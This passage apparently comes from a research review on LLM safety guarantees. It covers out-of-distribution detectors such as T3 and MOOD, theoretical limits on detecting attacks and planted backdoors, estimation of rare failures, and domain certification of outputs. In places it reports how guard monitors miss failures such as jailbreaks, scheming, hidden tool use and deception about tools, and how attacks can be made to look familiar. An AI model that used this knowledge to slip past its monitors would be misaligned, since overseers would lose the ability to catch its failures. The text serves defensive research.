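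Both theorems also assume that the correct label of each input stays the same, so they do not apply when a company changes its policy on what counts as harmful. Both rely on a batch of test examples, but a chatbot has to answer each prompt as it arrives. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the method afterwards, for example once a day, to flag items for inspection. That helps a website remove an offensive image, but a chatbot's harmful answer may already have caused harm by then.

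### Modelling acceptable prompts

Detectors for language models also abstain on unfamiliar prompts, but without these guarantees. Early detectors measured a prompt's perplexity, which is high when a language model gives the tokens a low probability on average. Readable machine-optimised strings can evade such filters, and a question in the past tense has ordinary perplexity.

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, compare prompts by meaning instead. Their detector, T3, learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones:

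1. Three encoder models each convert a prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. For each encoder, T3 computes four measures of how close the new prompt is to the safe ones. Two of them ask whether it is as near to a safe prompt as that prompt's own neighbours are. The other two ask whether safe prompts are as near to it as its neighbours in the batch of new prompts.
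3. A statistical model fitted to these twelve measures on safe prompts scores how unusual the new prompt is.

Ganguly and colleagues say they report the share of safe prompts flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of harmful ones. For the two versions of T3, this share was 2% to 21% on six collections of toxic text and 16% to 88% on six collections of attacks and harmful requests. It was at least 45% on five of the attack and harmful-request collections.

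The reported false-alarm rates seem to be the share of harmful prompts that T3 lets through when it accepts 95% of safe ones. One test used 250 safe prompts and 46 attacks that disguise a harmful request as a student's question. Its reported rate of 4.35% matches two of the 46 attacks but no whole number of the 250 safe prompts. Another test used 1,500 safe prompts and 600 harmful ones, and its reported rate of 22.17% matches 133 of the 600 but no whole number of the 1,500. If this reading is right, T3 did impressively well on the disguised attacks, catching 44 of 46, but it missed between 45% and 88% of the harmful prompts in five collections while flagging one safe prompt in 20.

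T3 also depends heavily on the other new prompts in the batch. In a separate experiment on four benchmarks, the reported rate was 21% to 35% with only the two measures that ignore those prompts, and 0.1% to 1.6% with all four measures. This fits the theory, which requires unlabelled test examples. However, T3 may do worse when a single attack arrives among thousands of harmless prompts, as in real traffic, than when a batch contains many similar attacks.

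The paper reports almost constant performance across 14 languages and nearly perfect results for harmful prompts about code. But the harmless prompts in these tests came from the general safe collection, not from the same languages or subjects as the harmful ones, so a detector that flagged everything in Japanese would have done just as well on the Japanese test.

The choice of safe examples also matters. When Ganguly and colleagues used a "safe" set that itself contained a lot of profanity, neither T3 nor the other methods they tried separated it from the harmful set significantly better than chance.

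### Failures outside a monitor's training set

Testing whether a detector catches unfamiliar failures is difficult because published guard models have already had extensive safety training. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, solve this by training their own monitors on a restricted dataset. Their benchmark, MOOD, provides about 85,000 labelled conversations for training a guard model and seven test sets of failures excluded from the training data. The researchers used a language-model judge to check samples for overlap. The failures may still have appeared in pretraining, so "out-of-distribution" here refers to the monitor's later training.

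They combined the guard model with two detectors of unfamiliar conversations. One measures perplexity, using a language model fine-tuned on the safe training conversations. The other uses the numbers z that the guard model computes in its final hidden layer. From the safe training conversations, it takes their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then calculates the Mahalanobis distance

√((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

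This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where safe conversations vary little. The system adds a multiple of the detectors' score to the guard's score and flags a conversation if the total exceeds a threshold. Feng and colleagues set the threshold so that the system flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table gives the share of unsafe conversations caught with a guard based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

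| Type of failure | Guard alone | Guard with both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

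The reported average detection rate rose from 38.8% to 45.7%, but these averages include the familiar conversations. On the seven unfamiliar types alone, detection rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. Detection of jailbreaks improved substantially, though the system still missed 30% of them. It caught almost none of the last three types.

Feng and colleagues offer explanations for the weak results. Perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, so a few unusual words in a lie about a tool barely affect it. The guard's internal representations may also lose distinctions that did not matter in training, which would lead the Mahalanobis detector to score some new failures as familiar.

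The detectors still seem worth adding. In another family of models, the best combination of detectors and a 1.5-billion-parameter guard matched or outperformed a 32-billion-parameter guard without detectors. Training guards on more types of failure was a less reliable remedy. For most types, guards trained on the other six and tested on the seventh performed about as well as the pooled flags of separate guards, each trained on one extra type.

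### Harmless prompts are unfamiliar too

People who write in rare languages, paste in code or use a new file format usually have harmless reasons. MOOD tests how a system handles harmless but unfamiliar prompts, using 500 safe conversations that the researchers machine-translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but the system flagged 98.4% once the Mahalanobis detector was added.

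Such rates would be unmanageable for a large service. Suppose it receives a million requests a day, including 5,000 harmless ones in Swahili and 100 jailbreaks. At the rates Feng and colleagues measured, the guard with the Mahalanobis detector would flag about 65 of the jailbreaks, 4,920 of the Swahili requests and 9,949 of the other harmless requests. Only about one flag in 230 would be for a jailbreak. If a person spent one minute on each flag, the reviews would take about 249 hours a day. If the service instead refused every flagged request, it would refuse about 98% of the harmless requests in Swahili.

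Adding just 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut false alarms in Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%, and detection of the seven types of failure stayed about the same. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove such false alarms. But MOOD has no harmful Swahili conversations, so the experiment did not test whether the system would still catch those. Once the detector treats Swahili as familiar, catching a harmful request in Swahili depends mainly on the guard, whose training data contained no harmful examples in that language. Retraining the detector this way may therefore make attacks in low-resource languages possible again.

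The same difficulty arises for any form of prompt that harmless users need. The detector must accept poems if people often ask for help with them, but the safety training may contain hardly any harmful poems. Kalai and Kanade warn that abstention should not become an excuse for failing to collect representative data. Here, representative data would have to include harmful examples as well as harmless ones.

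### Attacks that look familiar

Attackers can also try to evade the detector. In 2019, Sehwag and colleagues found that slightly altered unfamiliar images could get past detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten methods they examined for detecting adversarial examples. The 46 disguised attacks that T3 handled well came from earlier work, so nobody had optimised them against T3.

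A detector still makes the attacker's task harder. The prompt has to be unusual enough to avoid a refusal but ordinary enough to avoid the detector, and disguising a cipher as normal text may remove whatever made it effective. The attacker has more options when the detector accepts many kinds of prompt that the safety training does not cover.

For some tasks, theory rules out reliable detection. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) study a game in which an attacker sends inputs to a defender, who may classify them or raise an alarm. They define a transferable attack as an efficient method for producing inputs that cause many errors in any model the defender could train with given resources. They also require that no program of limited size can tell these inputs from ordinary data much better than by guessing.

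Głuch and colleagues construct a task with an undetectable attack, using encryption that allows calculations on data without decrypting it. The attacker needs less computation than the defender. A detector of unfamiliar inputs can't stop the attack, because the attacker's inputs look just like familiar data. Głuch and colleagues also prove that tasks of bounded VC dimension always allow a defence, which agrees with Goldwasser's result. Their construction shows that undetectable attacks can exist, but it doesn't show that harmful requests to a chatbot are among them.

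Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, reach a similar limit for backdoors. Their game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker replaces f with a function that behaves differently on the trigger but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
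4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to work out which.

Because the trigger comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs, a defender can't detect it by looking for unusual inputs. A defender with unlimited computing power can instead learn from random examples what the function should do on the given input, then compare this with what it does. This works if ε, the fraction of inputs on which the altered function differs from the original, is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension. If d is 1,000, the two functions would have to differ on far fewer than one input in 1,000.

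Realistic defenders have limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence against deliberately hidden backdoors works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which can represent any efficient computation. Some narrower classes can be defended, such as small decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs, for which detection takes no longer than running the tree once. The impossibility result does not cover ordinary jailbreaks, which exploit weaknesses that nobody planted.

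Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that for some language models, no filter that uses much less compute than the model can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

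## Bounding rarer failures and every possible prompt

Detectors of unfamiliar prompts can miss attacks that look ordinary, so some researchers try to strengthen robustness guarantees. One approach is to estimate failure probabilities too small to measure by sampling. Another is to limit what a system can output, whatever prompt it receives.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

From 3,000 clean draws, the company can't tell a failure rate of one in a million from one in a billion. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two types of method for telling such rates apart with a limited number of runs.

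Importance sampling draws prompts from a different distribution, S, chosen to make failures more common, and then corrects for the change. Let 1_F(x) be 1 if prompt x is in the failure set F and 0 otherwise. Then

P(F) = the average of (P(x) / S(x)) · 1_F(x) over prompts x drawn from S.

Suppose the company draws half of its test prompts from the Zulu requests, which make up one in 100,000 of its pool. Zulu requests are then 50,000 times as common in the test as under P, so each Zulu failure counts as 1/50,000 of a failure. If every Zulu request fails, the estimated failure rate is 0.5 × 1/50,000, or 0.00001, which is the correct one in 100,000.

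The testers in this example already knew about Zulu, but Wu and Hilton's methods search for a useful S automatically. Both use the gradient, which indicates how a small change to the prompt would affect the output. One method adjusts the probability of each token separately, according to how much more likely it makes the rare output on average. The other takes a random walk through possible prompts, changing one token at a time. Its steps are adapted from GCG, the algorithm for building jailbreak suffixes.

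If these searches find no failing prompt, the estimate is zero, but this doesn't justify a tighter upper bound than ordinary sampling would unless the testers assume something about where the failures are. The probabilities under S must add up to 1, so making some prompts more common makes others rarer, and the failures may be among the rarer ones.

Activation extrapolation does not need to find a failing prompt. It fits a distribution to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, or to the scores it calculates from them, and estimates how often they would lead to the rare output. Wu and Hilton's main version, which can be called recombination, has four steps:

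1. Run the model on n random prompts and record the activations just before it chooses a token.
2. Split each set of activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample.
3. Combine every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial sets of activations.
4. Calculate the share of these that would produce the rare output.

With 65,536 prompts, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. However, the method treats the two parts as independent, and uncorrelated parts may still depend on each other. Suppose a failure requires two features that each occur in one prompt in 10,000. The failure rate is one in 100 million if the features are independent, but one in 10,000 if they always occur together.

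### Results on small models

Wu and Hilton tested these methods on transformer language models with only one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters and Spanish words, and drew each token of a prompt independently. As a stand-in for failure, they used the model choosing a particular next token. For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion random prompts and selected 256 tokens with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then tested how well each method estimated these probabilities using at most 65,536 runs.

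They scored the estimates with a loss based on z, the true probability divided by the estimate:

loss = z − ln z − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. Both importance sampling methods did better than recombination, which did better than a simple bell-curve fit. The bell-curve fit barely improved on giving every token the same estimate. Adjusting tokens separately worked better on smaller models, and the random walk worked better on larger ones, perhaps because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

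Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because searching for failures can be infeasible even when their probability is easy to estimate. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a string that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but one can estimate that hash's probability by treating the outputs as random.

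The experiment differs greatly from jailbreaks. Tokens in real prompts are not independent, and a developer could simply block a single unwanted token. Harmful answers usually span many tokens and can take many forms.

### A score for estimates of zero

The loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the measured probabilities. Someone testing a real system would not have those probabilities. In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a scoring rule that needs no such adjustment. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the loss is

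∫ (t − q) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, taken from t = q to t = p.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p is zero. The exponent α sets the penalty for underestimating relative to overestimating. When α is 2 and ε is zero, the rule is the same as Wu and Hilton's. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gives about the same loss as one ten times too high. The rule is "proper", meaning the expected loss is lowest when the estimate is the true probability. Parulekar and Liu average over many events, weighting each loss so that a given relative error counts about equally for common and rare events.

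They also tested a new method on the same three models, for the same range of probabilities. The method starts with random sets of activations, keeps those closest to producing the rare token, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats the selection and copying. The token's estimated probability is the product of the fractions kept in each round. If a tenth are kept in each of nine rounds, for example, the estimate is 10⁻⁹.

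The ranking depended on how heavily the score penalised underestimates. At α = 1.5, the new method did best on the one- and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. At α = 2, where the penalty is heavier, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, so their earlier lead may have depended partly on Wu and Hilton's adjustment.

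Overestimating is usually the safer mistake in a safety test, but a method that tends to overestimate does not guarantee an upper bound. The measured probabilities of the rarest tokens are also uncertain. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability has a standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence and do not claim that the estimates bound harmful behaviour under arbitrary prompts.

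### Training against distributions that an attacker finds

Developers can also train a model to lower its estimated failure probability, if they can calculate how the estimate changes with the model's parameters. Wu and Hilton note that with importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, because the method finds failing prompts and the developer trains on them. Training against an estimate from activation extrapolation might reduce failures that nobody has found.

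Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, have proposed going further by letting an attacker search for whole distributions of prompts. The attacker looks for a distribution with a high estimated failure rate, the developer trains the model to lower that estimate, and the two steps repeat. For example, an attacker who suspects that invented ciphers cause failures might propose a distribution of prompts written in many such ciphers, without knowing which one works. If one in ten million of these prompts causes a failure, a sample would probably contain no failures, but a good estimator would still detect the risk.

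Even so, each estimate applies only to the distribution the attacker specifies. Wu and Hilton suggest making a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the model might receive, but the probability of any one prompt is then tiny. If all 20-token prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000 are equally likely, each has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴. To rule out a single failing prompt, the developer would have to show that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹⁴. The experiments covered rates only down to 10⁻⁹.

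Paul Christiano has described a deliberately difficult case in which a model behaves well until a prompt contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. The model can check the factors by multiplying them. Testers who don't know the factors can't write a distribution of prompts in which they are reasonably likely to appear, so even a perfect estimate of the failure rate would be astronomically small, and training would have almost no effect on the hidden behaviour.

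The training could also lower the estimate without lowering the true failure rate, for instance by changing the activations so that the independence assumption becomes less accurate. An attacker who doesn't know of any failures may also find it very hard to describe a distribution of realistic prompts that makes them likely. The proposal could still improve on ordinary adversarial training if it reduces some failures that a search for individual prompts would miss.

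### Limiting the output for every prompt

Restricting a system's responses avoids the need to choose a prompt distribution. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) does this for systems with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot for health questions. The aim is to stop users from getting the chatbot to answer questions on other subjects, such as how to commit tax fraud.

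Their method uses two models. A capable general model, L, reads the prompt and writes a response. A much smaller guide model, G, has learned only from text about the permitted subject and never sees the user's prompt. Let L(y | x) be the probability that L gives response y to prompt x, let G(y) be the probability that G writes y without a prompt, and let N be the number of tokens in y. The system then works as follows:

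1. L generates a response y to the prompt x.
2. The system returns y if log₂(L(y | x) / G(y)) ≤ k · N, where k is a threshold that the developer chooses.
3. Otherwise, L tries again. After T rejected attempts, the system declines to answer.

The rule rejects a response if L finds it much more probable than G does. Let M(y | x) be the probability that the whole system returns y. Then, for every prompt x,

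M(y | x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

The bound follows from the rejection rule. The system rejects y whenever L(y | x) exceeds 2^(kN) · G(y), so each attempt returns y with probability at most 2^(kN) · G(y), and T attempts return it with probability at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y). This limit does not depend on the prompt x, so it also holds for ciphers, poems and suffixes that nobody has invented yet.

### A worked example

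The table covers two ten-token responses, one giving medical advice and the other explaining tax fraud. It uses per-token probabilities from an illustration by Emde and colleagues, with k = 2 and T = 1.

| | Medical advice | Tax fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each token under L | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of each token under G | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| log₂ of the ratio, per token | 1 | 3.3 |
| Decision at k = 2 | Return | Reject |
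| Limit on the response's probability, for any prompt | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Suppose an attacker finds a prompt that raises L's probability for each token of the tax-fraud response to 0.9. The system still rejects the response, because the ratio is even larger. The system accepts this response only if L's probability per token is at most 0.04 on average, and L would then write it at most about once in 10¹⁴ attempts. The attacker therefore needs a prompt that makes L very unlikely to write the response the attacker wants.

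However, this limit applies to one exact wording, and tax fraud can be explained in many ways. Suppose 25 different tokens would work at each of the ten positions, each with a probability of 0.01 under G. There are then about 95 trillion possible explanations, and their limits add up to 1. The guarantee makes each explanation extremely unlikely but still allows the system to give one or another of them every time.

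More generally, the chance of any forbidden response of N tokens is at most T · 2^(kN) times the chance that G writes one. In the medical experiment described below, k = 5.35 best separated permitted from forbidden responses. For 20 tokens, 2^(kN) is about 1.6 × 10³², so the limit is useful only if G's chance of writing a forbidden response of that length is well below 10⁻³². G receives no prompt, so this is a failure probability under a fixed distribution, and rare-event methods could in principle estimate it. But 10⁻³² is far smaller than any probability in the experiments of Wu and Hilton or Parulekar and Liu.

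### Measured limits and refusals

Emde and colleagues consider the total impractical to compute. Their domain certificate instead gives the largest limit for any single forbidden response, which they approximate using a dataset of such responses. The inequality holds for every response, but a forbidden response outside the dataset could have a higher limit than the certificate states.

They tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. In the medical test, L was the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and G had 184 million parameters. The forbidden responses were answers to general-knowledge questions on other subjects.

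With k set so that the system rejected 10% of permitted responses, in all three tests 95% of the forbidden responses had limits below 10⁻¹⁰. Any particular long response is improbable, so a comparison with L is more informative. In the medical test, 99% of the limits were at least a million times lower than the probability L assigned to the same response after an ordinary prompt.

In the medical setting, a certificate of 10⁻⁵ for every response in the dataset required rejecting about 15% of permitted responses. Emde and colleagues also used PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, and counted a question as correct only if L chose the right option and the system would have accepted a correct written answer. The score fell from 73.4% without the restriction to 66.7% with a certificate of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰.

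A certificate that bounds the probability of each forbidden response separately gives a weaker bound for the whole set. Emde and colleagues suggest a certificate of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that receives ten requests per second and can tolerate one response from a forbidden set per year. The service receives about 315 million requests a year, so this certificate is strict enough if the set contains only one response. If the set contains 1,000 responses, the certificate allows up to about 315 forbidden responses a year.

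### What the restriction costs

The system may need to generate several responses before it accepts one, and the developer has to train G. Emde and colleagues used a G much smaller than L, which kept this extra work modest. The larger drawback is that the system must reject any response to which G assigns too low a probability, including useful answers. If G was trained only on English medical text, the system will probably refuse to answer a health question in Swahili.

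The restriction also does little to prevent harm within the permitted subject. G may barely distinguish a wrong dose of a medicine from the right one, since only a number changes. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that G might not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. G also lacks the context of the question. In their example, a tax chatbot correctly answers "Once a year" when someone asks how often a tax report is due, but it might give the same answer when someone asks how often to shower.

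A system that refuses every request would satisfy any such bound, because it never gives a forbidden response. A low bound is therefore informative only alongside the share of legitimate requests the system answers.

### What a general assistant would need

A general assistant isn't limited to a narrow subject, so G would have to learn from harmless text of every kind while assigning harmful text a very low probability. But harmful and harmless answers often share most of their vocabulary and facts, so if G writes competently about chemistry, it may also assign an appreciable probability to dangerous instructions.

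The acceptance rule also causes problems when a prompt almost determines the right response. Suppose a user asks the assistant to correct one spelling mistake in a letter. L gives the corrected letter a probability close to 1, so the system can accept it only if 2^(kN) · G(y) is also close to 1 or higher. A limit that high rules out almost nothing, which is harmless for the letter, but the same k applies to harmful responses. The protection therefore depends on how much less probable harmful text is than ordinary letters under G.

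A developer could replace G with a classifier that checks every response for harm. If the system returns only responses that pass this check, the developer can guarantee that the output passes the classifier for every possible prompt, without statistics or a proof about the language model. But the guarantee prevents harm only if the classifier recognises harm in whatever the model writes. An attacker could ask for the answer in a cipher or spread it over several harmless-looking responses.

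The same difficulty affects estimates of rare failures. Wu and Hilton suggest that a tester could define complicated failures, such as buggy code, by asking another language model whether they have occurred. This definition is precise, but the estimator then measures the probability that the other model reports a failure, so the estimate is only as reliable as that model's judgement of harm.

Guaranteeing harmless output for every prompt would therefore require a definition of harm that remains accurate on unfamiliar text. Restricting the assistant to plain English responses would make this easier, because a judge would have fewer forms of output to understand. But it would also prevent the assistant from translating, writing code or helping people who don't read English.
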